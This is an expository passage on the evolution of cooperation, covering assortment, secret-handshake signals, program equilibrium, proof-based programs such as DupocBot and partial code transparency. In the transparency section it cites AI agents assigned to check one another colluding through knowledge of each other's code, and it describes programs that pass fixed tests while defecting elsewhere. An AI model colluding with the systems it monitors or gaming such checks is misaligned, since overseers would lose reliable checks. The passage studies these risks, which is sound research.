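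Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, put Grafen's model into a finite population with exponential fitness. For the donation game, they find that a lone cooperator is e^(w(N − 1)(3r − 1)) times as likely to take over as a lone defector. Cooperators therefore have the advantage when r exceeds one third, whatever the population size, but being above or below this threshold makes little difference in a small population. If w = 0.1 and mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, then at r = 1/2 a population of ten consists entirely of cooperators about 61 per cent of the time, and a population of 100 more than 99 per cent of the time. At r = 1/4 the figures are 44 and 8 per cent.

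All of this takes r as given. In software, r depends on how the experimenter pairs programs and where new copies go. Shuffling the whole pool before each game makes r zero, while placing each copy beside its parent and pairing neighbours makes it high, as on the grid of machine-code programs described in a later section. The value of r can also change as the population evolves, because cooperators have more contact with defectors once their cluster breaks up. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) quotes a warning that a rule such as 3r > 1 may give the direction of selection at one moment, but a long-run prediction must also account for how r changes.

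### Why selection can keep a dominated act

Defection strictly dominates cooperation in the donation game, because its payoff is 1 higher whatever the other player does. Under random pairing, the replicator dynamics eliminate any strictly dominated act. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, Skyrms (1994) showed that a strictly dominated act can survive when pairing is correlated.

The dominance argument compares two acts against the same partner, but selection depends on the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, who have different partners under assortment. Suppose half the population cooperates and r is 1/2. A cooperator then meets another cooperator 75 per cent of the time and earns 1.25 on average, while a defector meets a cooperator 25 per cent of the time and earns 0.75. With random pairing, cooperators in the same population earn 0.5 and defectors earn 1.5.

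Philosophers had already argued about a calculation of this kind. In *The Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should weight each possible outcome of an act by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Critics objected that this can recommend an act merely because it is evidence of a good outcome. If you play against someone who thinks much as you do, your cooperation is evidence that the other player will cooperate, even though it doesn't cause them to. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is a reason to cooperate. The dispute doesn't arise in a population under selection, because nobody is deliberating. A program multiplies according to what its copies earn, so the relevant probabilities are its chances of meeting each type given its own type, whatever causes the correlation. Skyrms concluded that Jeffrey's formula is the right one for evolution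 with correlated pairing.

Maynard Smith and Price's test of stability assumes random pairing, so Skyrms also had to replace it. He adapted Jeffrey's idea of a ratifiable choice, one that still looks best once the agent has settled on it. In his version, a program passes if, when nearly everyone uses it, it earns more than any alternative. Cooperation passes at r = 1/2 because a rare defector among cooperators meets its own kind half the time and averages 1.5, while the cooperators earn 2.

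### A signal among mutants

A program may have no influence over whom it meets. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson described a mutant that does not need such influence. The mutant sends a signal, the "secret handshake", without reducing its payoff, and acts according to whether its partner sends the signal too.

Suppose a few of these mutants appear among unconditional defectors. Each mutant signals before every game. If the partner is silent, the mutant defects and earns 0, as the residents do. If the partner signals, both cooperate and earn 2. When mutants make up a share m of the population, they average 2m and the residents average 0. A lone mutant is no worse off than its neighbours, and two or more are better off. Tit-for-tat had to reach 1 in 18 before it could spread among defectors, but the handshake has no such threshold. In a Moran process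 with 100 members and w = 0.1, a lone handshaker takes over about 3.5 per cent of the time, against 1 per cent for a neutral mutant and about four in a million for an unconditional cooperator.

Robson's argument covers any game with several evolutionarily stable outcomes, some better for everyone than others. A population might be stuck with an inferior convention because anyone who departs from it alone does worse. A mutant that can recognise other mutants follows the old convention with the residents and a better one with its own kind. Once the better convention has taken over, nobody gains by leaving it.

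The mutants need a signal that the residents don't already use. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020) reviews two obstacles that earlier economists had pointed out. If the residents already send every available message, the mutants can't recognise one another. Residents might also respond to an unfamiliar signal by lowering the mutants' payoffs below those of the residents. Residents that defect unconditionally can't do this in the donation game, since they already give their partners nothing.

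### Imitators

In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that sends the signal and then defects can destroy the cooperation that the handshake makes possible. Against a handshaker it earns 3, and the handshaker earns −1. If a share h of the population are true handshakers and a share i are imitators, a handshaker averages 2h − i and an imitator 3h. The imitator's lead is h + i, the share of the population that signals, so it grows as more programs signal. In the end everyone signals and nobody cooperates. Robson therefore said that a population could cooperate temporarily in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but not permanently. He thought his argument made cooperation ultimately inevitable in the repeated game. García and van Veelen later proved that every equilibrium of the repeated game is open to indirect invasion, so cooperation may arrive without lasting.

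After the imitators have won, handshakers with a different signal can invade them just as the original handshakers invaded the silent defectors. Silent defectors can also return. In Heller and Mohlin's *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), where signalling slightly lowers an agent's payoff, handshakers replace silent defectors, imitators replace the handshakers, and silent defectors then replace the imitators because they avoid that loss.

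*Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) examined how much cooperation occurs over such cycles. This working paper reported that cooperation occurs half the time on average as the probability of mutation goes to zero. The 2001 journal version states only that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time.

The population would be expected to cooperate half the time if new handshakes and imitators arose and succeeded equally often, but in a finite population their success rates may differ. With 100 members and w = 0.1, a lone imitator takes over from handshakers about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for a new handshake among defectors. If both mutants arise at the same rate, the population cooperates about 26 per cent of the time. Without signals it would cooperate about 0.004 per cent of the time, so even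 a signal that anyone can copy makes a large difference.

Wiseman and Yilankaya's simulations with mutation rates above zero sometimes produced long periods of cooperation. Cooperation was more common when the payoff for mutual cooperation was much higher than for mutual defection and only slightly lower than for exploiting a cooperator. Surprisingly, raising the reward for exploitation increased cooperation in some cases.

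### Many signals, or only one

*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) describes a simulation in which 1,800 agents chose among 100 signals, each with a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5. Each agent inherited a tendency to send certain signals and a list of the signals it would cooperate with. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation persisted but defection remained more common. In the most frequent kind of encounter, one agent cooperated and the other defected. When a signal drew cooperation, it spread, attracted exploiters and gave way to other signals. A signal's frequency depended less on its cost than on its net return, which included the cooperation it currently attracted.

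The researchers also tried to reproduce this result with equations that ignored correlations between agents' signals and responses. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could not last under these equations, so the theory had to include the correlations that come from rare signals, inheritance and clustering. Agents that send a rare signal are likely to descend from the same recent ancestor, so they tend to share its habit of cooperating with others that send it. This makes the handshake look like another form of assortment. It works as long as agents inherit the signal and the disposition to cooperate together, but imitators send the signal without cooperating.

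The prospects are worse with one signal and random pairing. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) let players either send a free signal or stay silent before a donation game. Programs had a reasoning charge deducted from their payoff if their behaviour depended on the signal or their own signal was misleading. This deduction brings back the threshold that Robson's mutant avoided. If it is 0.1 in this report's donation game, handshakers who make up a share m of the population earn 2m − 0.1 among unconditional defectors, so they lose ground when their share is below 5 per cent.

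In Song and colleagues' simulations, cooperation failed in a randomly mixed population, and random changes of strategy barely helped. Cooperation survived on networks where each player had about four neighbours, and was most common when roughly one update in 1,000 was a random change. Changes at this rate broke up groups of defectors without destroying groups of cooperators. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) likewise found that free, non-binding signals alone could not sustain cooperation in a randomly mixed population.

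Evidence of past conduct is harder to fake than a signal. In *Observations on Cooperation*, players see a few of their partner's earlier actions. Newcomers that use this information can replace the imitators and establish cooperation that handshakers can't disrupt.

### Opening moves as a handshake

A program in a repeated game can use its opening moves as a signal, or handshake. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Vincent Knight and three co-workers report finding such handshakes in simulations. They ran a Moran process for every pair of 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in populations of 2 to 14. They started each pair from three mixtures: one copy of the first strategy, an even split, and one copy of the second.

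The strategies that were best at invading differed from those that were best at resisting invasion. In a population of 14, a lone neutral newcomer takes over the population 7 per cent of the time. The best invader, a 16-state automaton that an evolutionary algorithm had bred for high tournament scores, averaged 21 per cent. Strong invaders generally didn't defect first, but they retaliated when an opponent did. The best resister was Collective Strategy, a hand-written program that cooperates on its first move and defects on its second. If an opponent opens the same way, it cooperates until that opponent defects. It defects against everyone else. When it held 13 of the 14 places, it resisted takeover by the lone newcomer 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a neutral strategy.

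These are the ranks of some of the programs among the 164, in populations of 14:

| Program | Opening used as a handshake | Rank as invader | Rank as resister |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective Strategy** | cooperate, defect | 23 | 1 |
| **TF1** | cooperate, cooperate, defect | 46 | 2 |
| **TF2** | cooperate, defect, defect | 30 | 3 |
| **TF3** | none | 16 | 13 |
| **Unconditional defector** | none | 101 | 102 |
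| **An extortioner** | none | 145 | 117 |

A lone newcomer plays almost all its matches against strangers, so it has to score well against them. A program that already makes up most of the population plays mainly against its own copies, so treating a stranger badly does little harm to its overall score. In populations of two, where no program can meet its own copy unless it has already taken over, the unconditional defector ranked second and the extortioner 16th.

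In a donation game with ten rounds on average (δ = 0.9), two copies of Collective Strategy earn 18.2 each, because both defect in the second round as part of the handshake, while two tit-for-tat players earn 20 each. When the two programs meet, Collective Strategy earns 4.7 and tit-for-tat 1.1. A lone player of either strategy therefore fails in a population of the other.

Retaliation also protects Collective Strategy from the imitator that ruined Robson's mutant. A program that performs the right opening and then defects in every round earns 4.4 against Collective Strategy, while the residents earn 18.2 from one another. Without retaliation, the imitator would earn 26.3 and invade. Handshake, a program in the study that lacks this safeguard, ranked sixth at resisting invasion. Collective Strategy is still vulnerable to drift, as tit-for-tat is. Programs that perform the opening and then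 cooperate unconditionally can accumulate until imitators can invade. Knight's simulations could not have revealed this because they pitted only two strategies against each other at a time, without mutation.

### How the handshakes arose in training

The handshakes in TF1 and TF2 arose without anyone designing them. The researchers evolved both strategies, along with TF3, for this study in fewer than 50 generations. Their algorithm made random changes to finite-state automata and kept the ones that most often took over a population split evenly at the start with another strategy, averaged over a selection of 150 opponents.

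In an evenly split population, a program does well if it cooperates with its copies but not with the opponent, so it has to tell them apart. Its signal must include at least one defection, because many other programs also begin by cooperating. Defecting is risky, though, because some strategies never forgive it and some react especially badly to it in the opening round. TF1 first defects in the third round and TF2 in the second.

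The paper attributes the handshakes to the training goal, because strategies trained for high scores didn't develop them. But TF3 had the same goal as the strategies with handshakes and didn't develop one. Its training differed in using a smaller population and flipping 1 per cent of moves at random. This noise could plausibly explain the difference, since a single wrong move can make a program mistake its own copy for a stranger. With only one automaton from each set-up, the study can't establish the cause. An earlier project had designed a handshake with error correction that resisted invasion well even with noise.

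The points lost through a handshake probably also explain why programs that looked for their own copies did badly in the LessWrong contest. Among 22 equally common strategies, a program with a distinctive opening would have provoked retaliation in many of its matches and benefited from recognition in only about one in 22.

A program that relies on a handshake recognises others by their behaviour rather than their code, so it can mistake a different program for its own kind. TF2 cooperates with two hand-written programs that happen to use similar openings, and a program called Prober 4 establishes cooperation with TF1 after about 20 rounds. Programmers can also arrange such recognition deliberately, as the members of a clone alliance did in a 2020 contest (covered in a later section). Programs that compare source code exactly, the subject of the next section, are less likely to misidentify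 one another.

### Rival cliques and the cost of recognition

An agent may recognise its own kind without favouring it. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had language models contribute points to a shared pot and told some of them they were playing against themselves. In the first experiment, when both players had instructions to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o contributed about 2 points fewer out of 10 if told it was playing itself than if told it was playing "another AI agent". When both had instructions to be selfish, it contributed about 3 points more. The differences were much smaller with reworded instructions. Selection had not shaped these models for the game, whereas it spreads handshakers because they favour one another.

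That favouritism can divide a population. Suppose two groups of handshakers use different signals. Each group's members cooperate with each other and defect against the other group, so in the donation game the members of a group that makes up a fraction a of the population earn an average of 2a each. Two equal groups average 1 per player, half of what a single group would earn, and five equal groups average 0.4. Under the replicator equation the division doesn't last, because the largest group earns the most per player and replaces the others.

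In a second set of *Comments on evolution of cooperation*, Sobkowicz (2003) simulated conditions under which cooperation can last. Players contested a resource worth 12. Two doves shared it and got 6 each. A hawk meeting a dove took all 12 and left the dove with 0. Two hawks fought, losing 4 each, and ended with 2 each. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Sobkowicz added six groups whose members behaved as doves towards each other and as hawks towards everyone else. Members could switch to a more successful group when they met someone from it. The population of 10,000 started with 9,200 doves.

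When recognition was free, the doves and hawks died out in all eight runs. One clique remained in four runs, two cliques in three runs, and four cliques in one run. Rival cliques survived because Sobkowicz assumed that small differences in payoff have no effect, arguing that luck and other influences swamp them in real life. A group therefore neither grew nor shrank if its payoff was close enough to the average, and members didn't switch groups for a small gain. Distance may also help rival groups survive. When Abolhasani and colleagues placed their agents on a grid, successful signals became patchier and lasted longer than in the mixed population.

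Sobkowicz then made recognition reduce each group member's payoff by l in every contest. Before that reduction, members of a clique get 6 from one another, where hawks would get 2, so recognition gains them 4 each time they meet. A single clique does better than the hawks only when its share of the population exceeds l/4, which is 25% when l is 1 and 50% when l is 2. If l exceeds 4, recognition never gives the clique an advantage.

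The outcome then depended heavily on the starting numbers. Two runs had a fee of 1.5 and identical settings except for the number of hawks at the start, with cliques making up the rest of the non-doves. In the run that started with 300 hawks, they took over the entire population. The run that started with 170 ended with 6,077 hawks coexisting with two cliques of about 2,000 members each.

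## Reading the opponent's code

A handshake fails in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma because a program can send the signal and then defect. The deception works only if the opponent can't read the program's code, which contains the instruction to defect. If each program receives the other's code before it acts, cooperation can persist in the one-shot game, even when programs meet at random.

### Program equilibrium

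Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, described a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the others, and its output is its player's action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to a different program while the others keep theirs.

The idea relies on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file of text, a point Tennenholtz credits to John von Neumann. A program can therefore read another program's text and its own, and compare them. Tennenholtz's example program cooperates if the other player's program matches it character for character, and defects otherwise.

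If both players of the donation game submit this program, the texts match and each player earns 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 0. Neither gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium. Mutual defection is also a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 0 from an opponent that always defects.

Many other outcomes qualify. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it, which is 0 in the donation game. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates half the time, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. Both players submit the same program, which carries out this bargain if the other program's text is identical and defects otherwise. The definition therefore doesn't determine which of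 these outcomes a population would reach.

### Exact copies under selection

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the exact-copy program CliqueBot and note that two earlier writers had described it. CliqueBot earns the same payoff as Robson's handshaker among unconditional defectors, so a few copies of it can also invade.

Once CliqueBot is common, imitators can't exploit it, because any program that behaves differently must have a different text. Drift can't undermine it either, because a mutant that differs in any way earns at most 0 from the residents, while the residents earn 2 from one another. CliqueBot therefore passes Maynard Smith and Price's test against every possible mutant, which no program for the repeated game can do.

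This protection makes CliqueBot's cooperation fragile. Renaming a variable doesn't change how a program behaves, but the renamed version and the original will defect against each other. So will two programs that implement the same idea in different languages. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. As with rival handshakes, the larger of two cliques wins, so an improved version of the program would need more than half the population before it earned more than the old one.

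An author could add a list of other acceptable texts, but it would cover only programs the author had thought of. Looser matching would accept imitators again. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament of open-source programs in which many entrants cooperated with any program whose code contained a string announcing cooperation. A defector can include the string too. Filan thought the rule didn't quite make sense, but that such tricks could be better than nothing for a program that can't analyse its opponent much.

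### Cooperating on proof

A more tolerant program would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. It could run the opponent's code or look for a proof about it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, analyses the first approach, which the next section covers.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe a program called DUPOC, or DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches every string of up to k characters for a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The version by Barasz and colleagues, called FairBot, has no limit on proof length.

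The proofs are written in a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules of inference. This is usually Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, or an extension of it. Peano Arithmetic can express claims about programs because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers.

If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because DupocBot cooperates only when there is a proof that the opponent does too. Against a program that always defects (DefectBot), the search must fail, so DupocBot defects. Against one that always cooperates (CooperateBot), a short proof exists, because the code returns the same action whatever its input. DupocBot finds this proof and cooperates unless the length limit k is tiny. With a limit of ten characters, for example, no proof would fit and DupocBot would defect.

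Two copies playing each other both cooperate if k is large enough. This is harder to predict, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which looks like an endless regress that no finite proof could contain. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, over several talks, what the copies would do. After about five minutes of discussion, some 95 per cent predicted defection.

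### Why two copies cooperate

The explanation is a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement S, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

Let S be the statement that both copies of DupocBot cooperate. If S has a short enough proof, each copy finds a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperates itself, which makes S true. This follows from the code, so the proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove S, so both copies find a proof and cooperate.

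The proof of the theorem shows how the argument avoids the regress. For two copies of DupocBot, it runs as follows:

1. Construct a sentence L that says, "If L is provable, then both copies cooperate." Arithmetic allows a sentence to refer to itself, much as a program can print its own text.
2. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combined with what L says, this gives a proof that both copies cooperate.
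3. A proof that both copies cooperate causes them to cooperate, because of how their code works. So if L is provable, both copies cooperate. That is exactly what L says, so we have now proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, step 2 supplies a proof that both copies cooperate. The copies find it and do so.

The argument still works if the two programs have different texts. A proof that the first cooperates makes the second cooperate, and vice versa, so a proof that both cooperate makes both cooperate. Löb's theorem applies to this combined statement. Barasz and colleagues show that two such programs can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they use different formal systems.

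The same reasoning doesn't lead to mutual defection, because DupocBot defects when it fails to find a proof that the opponent will cooperate, not when it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. It never exploits an opponent and looks kinder than DupocBot, but two copies of it defect against each other, because for them a proof of defection is self-fulfilling.

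Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot exploits CupodBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for a specific formal system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in that system gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns one program into the other, so they must act in opposite ways when they meet. No program can exploit DupocBot, so DupocBot must be the one that defects.

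These results hold for a sufficiently large k. Critch (2016) proved the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, but how large k must be is unknown. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem. Searching for a proof by trying strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A search could be much faster if it tried likely proofs first, and Critch and colleagues point out that a program given the right proof at the start would finish almost at once. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* offers a different argument for cooperation, with proofs roughly a third as long.

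### Three programs in one population

Suppose CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot each make up a third of a large population and meet at random to play the donation game. The program on the left earns:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4/3 |

The population average is 10/9, so DupocBot's share grows and the other two shrink. DupocBot outscores CooperateBot as long as any defectors remain, since the only difference between them is that CooperateBot loses 1 whenever it meets a defector. Under the replicator equation the defectors eventually die out, leaving about 68 per cent DupocBot and 32 per cent CooperateBot.

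From then on everyone earns 2, and in a finite population the shares of CooperateBot and DupocBot drift at random. A rare defector earns 3 from each CooperateBot and nothing from DupocBot. If CooperateBots make up a share x of the population, the defector averages 3x, which exceeds 2 once x is above two thirds. In a population of 100 that starts with 32 CooperateBots, there is about a 48 per cent chance that drift takes them past two thirds before they die out. Unconditional cooperators could also spread by drift among tit-for-tat players and let defectors invade in almost the same way.

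The invasion need not end cooperation, though. Suppose a few defectors enter a population of 80 per cent CooperateBot and 20 per cent DupocBot. Under the replicator equation, they increase to about 18 per cent. By then the share of CooperateBots has fallen so much that the defectors earn less than average, and they die out, leaving about 45 per cent CooperateBot and 55 per cent DupocBot.

Defectors can take over for good only if DupocBot disappears. Even then, a new DupocBot mutant could invade them, with the same chance of success as a handshaker. Unlike the handshaker, DupocBot would not then be replaced by imitators, because it doesn't cooperate with a program that will defect against it.

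DupocBot is therefore vulnerable to drift, because it cooperates with other cooperators, including variants that defectors can exploit. CliqueBot prevents this drift by defecting against every variant.

### A library of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues studied selection in a larger set of programs, with the same payoffs:

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | always |
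| **DefectBot** | never |
| **TitForTatBot** | if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| **DBot** | if the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| **OBot** | if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| **EBot** | if the opponent defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a further test program |
| **DupocBot** | if it proves that the opponent will cooperate with it |
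| **CupodBot** | unless it proves that the opponent will defect against it |

TitForTatBot plays a single round, so it can't copy the opponent's previous move as the original tit-for-tat does. Instead, it runs the opponent's code against CooperateBot and makes whatever move the opponent makes. DBot, OBot and EBot also run the opponent's code.

Running the proof searches would have taken impractically long, so Duclaux and colleagues instead worked out the result of each pairing mathematically. A computer checked the proofs. This gave them a table of payoffs for all the pairs, from which they found every equilibrium of the game in which two players each choose one of the eight programs, or choose among them at random. The equilibria fall into three groups:

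- **Full cooperation.** Players use DupocBot, either alone or mixed with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both. Each earns 2.
- **Partial cooperation.** Players use CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. Both cooperate in 11 out of 18 matches, and each player averages 1.5.
- **Full defection.** Players use DefectBot, or mix it with OBot for up to a third of the time. Each earns 0.

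One limit of the fully cooperative group is a mixture of two thirds CooperateBot and one third DupocBot, the point at which defectors broke even in the three-program population. TitForTatBot can replace some of the DupocBots, because it also defects against DefectBot, but not all of them, because OBot exploits it. When TitForTatBot replaces as many as possible, the shares are 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DupocBot. DefectBot then earns 3 × 2/3 = 2, and OBot earns 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/9 = 2, so neither does better than the residents. With less than one ninth DupocBot, at least one of them would do better.

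Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random and followed each under the replicator equation to see which equilibria selection reaches. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived every time, with a final share between 15 and 100 per cent. In 955 populations it coexisted with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, in 30 with TitForTatBot alone and in seven with CooperateBot alone. In the other eight, only DupocBot remained.

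Although full defection is an equilibrium, none of these populations settled into it. Each began with some copies of DupocBot, which can spread among defectors from any starting share.

### A program written to single out DupocBot

Barasz and colleagues pointed out that no program can do best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that singles it out. Duclaux and colleagues added two such opponents, or "trolls", to the library. One cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, and the other with everyone except CupodBot. With the trolls added, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100 to 97.5 per cent.

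The troll that targets DupocBot gives DefectBot 3 and DupocBot 0, so defectors have an advantage while the troll lasts. By the time the troll disappears, DupocBot may be so rare that it hardly ever meets copies of itself, and in a population of DefectBot and OBot those copies are the only opponents from which it earns anything. DupocBot can then take an extremely long time to recover, and 23 of the 1,000 populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

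Full cooperation returned to 100 per cent when the library also included two programs that look for proofs of conditional statements. One of them, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. CIMCIC treats each of the original eight programs the same way DupocBot does, but the troll doesn't recognise it, and it survived alongside DupocBot in every population. Selection therefore seems to favour proof-based cooperation, of which DupocBot is only one form.

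### An unsettled question about proof length

The outcomes of DupocBot's matches with DBot and EBot depend on an open problem in logic. DBot cooperates with any program that defects against DefectBot, so it cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove within k characters that DBot will cooperate.

To do so, it has to prove that its own search would fail against DefectBot. The search would in fact fail, because a sound system has no proofs of false statements. But proving that no such proof exists up to length k amounts to proving that the system contains no contradiction up to about that length. The system can prove this for any particular length, since there are only finitely many strings to check, but nobody knows whether the shortest proof of it fits within about k characters.

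Duclaux and colleagues assumed in their main results that it doesn't fit. DupocBot then defects against DBot and EBot, earning 3 from each because they cooperate. So although DupocBot looks for a chance to cooperate, it can exploit a program whose cooperation is too hard to verify. If it does fit, DupocBot cooperates with both programs and no longer earns 3 from each. The fully cooperative equilibria remain, two more partly cooperative ones appear, and 95.9 per cent of the sampled populations reach full cooperation. The rest are still at full defection when the simulation ends.

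The same question applies to PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed as a less tolerant version of DupocBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot exploits it. In a population of PrudentBots that cooperate with one another, a CooperateBot would earn −1 from each resident, so CooperateBots could not accumulate by drift.

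PrudentBot cooperates with its own copies in the original design, which uses a stronger formal system for the second proof. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with limited proof length. This version cooperates with its own copies and with DupocBot if proofs that a search will fail fit within the limit, and defects against both if they don't. The answer to the open problem therefore also determines whether this remedy for drift works.

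### Partial transparency

Transparency is how much a program can learn about its opponent's code before acting. In the cases described so far, each program has read all of it. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that learn less, because AI agents assigned to check one another might use knowledge of each other's code to collude.

In their model, each program is given the probability that its opponent is each of the eight programs. These probabilities depend on which program the opponent really is, with more weight on programs similar to it. The program applies its usual rule to each candidate and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, called its caution. With a caution of 0.8, for example, it cooperates if the total is 0.85 and defects if it is 0.75.

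The researchers measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average. At 0 the information reveals nothing about the opponent, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. They judged how similar programs are in two ways, by comparing how they act against each member of the library and by comparing the structure of their code.

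With similarity based on behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every sampled population reached it. The other levels of caution from 0.5 upwards also had sharp thresholds. These are the lowest levels of transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation appeared:

| Caution | Similar behaviour | Similar code |
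|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more information before they cooperate, and programs that require certainty need full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations almost always ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural similarity, such as 0.13 to 0.15 at a caution of 0.8. In those ranges, the populations cycled among four programs, and both players cooperated in about a fifth of matches.

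The sharpness is probably due in large part to the decision rule. A small increase in transparency changes the probabilities only slightly, but it can push a total past the required level and switch a program from defection to cooperation. With only eight programs, a single switch can change the outcome for the whole population. Programs that cooperated more often as their confidence grew might show a more gradual change.

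The thresholds also depend on whether proofs of failed searches fit within k characters, which remains unsettled. If they do, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency, so cooperation no longer begins at a single point.

Partial transparency also removes DupocBot's protection against exploitation. It may cooperate because most of the candidate opponents would cooperate with it, even though the actual opponent is one that defects.

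Information about an opponent's program matters only if it bears on how the opponent will act. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Suppose each side sees only how the other's program behaves on a fixed set of test inputs. A program could behave well on those and defect on the rest, so passing the tests would be no reason to cooperate with it.

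### Programs outside the library

The replicator equation includes neither mutation nor drift, so a population that reaches full cooperation in these simulations stays there. In a finite population, the shares of DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot would change at random, because all three earn the same. If DupocBot died out, either DefectBot or OBot could always invade the remaining mixture, DefectBot by exploiting the CooperateBots and OBot by exploiting the TitForTatBots. How often this would happen, and how quickly DupocBot would return, depends on the population size and the mutation rate, which Duclaux and colleagues did not vary.

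The choice of programs matters too, as García and Traulsen found for the repeated game. CliqueBot isn't in the library. It defects against DupocBot because their texts differ, so DupocBot finds no proof that CliqueBot will cooperate and defects too. In a population of just these two programs, whichever makes up more than half earns more and takes over. If CliqueBot had been included, some populations would presumably have ended with only CliqueBots. Their members would still cooperate with each other, but selection would have favoured a disposition to help only exact copies.

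New programs could come from mutation or from authors, including the language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), discussed in a later section. In a population with many DupocBots, a newcomer does well only if its cooperation is easy to prove. If a program always cooperates but has tangled code, DupocBots may not cooperate with it, because their searches end before they find a proof. Their presence therefore favours readable code as well as cooperation. Critch and colleagues also note that DupocBots cooperate with other programs that reward easily verified cooperation, but leave open when a population containing DupocBots would evolve until every member rewarded such cooperation.

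## Simulating the opponent

Searching for proofs can take impractically long, and if the opponent is a large neural network, there may be no way to prove anything about what it will do. A simpler approach is for a program to run the opponent's code on the match they are about to play and copy the resulting move. This rule cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot.

Simulating the opponent fails when both programs do it. Ann's program runs Bob's to see what it does, but the simulated Bob's program runs Ann's, which runs Bob's again. Each run must wait for the next to finish, so none returns an action. DupocBot avoids a similar regress through Löb's theorem, but a program that only runs code can't do the same. Duclaux and colleagues concentrated on proofs for this reason. The simulating programs in their library avoid the problem by running the opponent only against fixed test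 programs such as CooperateBot.

### Ending the regress

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a remedy that takes about one extra line of code. With a small probability e, the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the resulting action. Oesterheld calls this program εGroundedFairBot, shortened here to GroundedBot.

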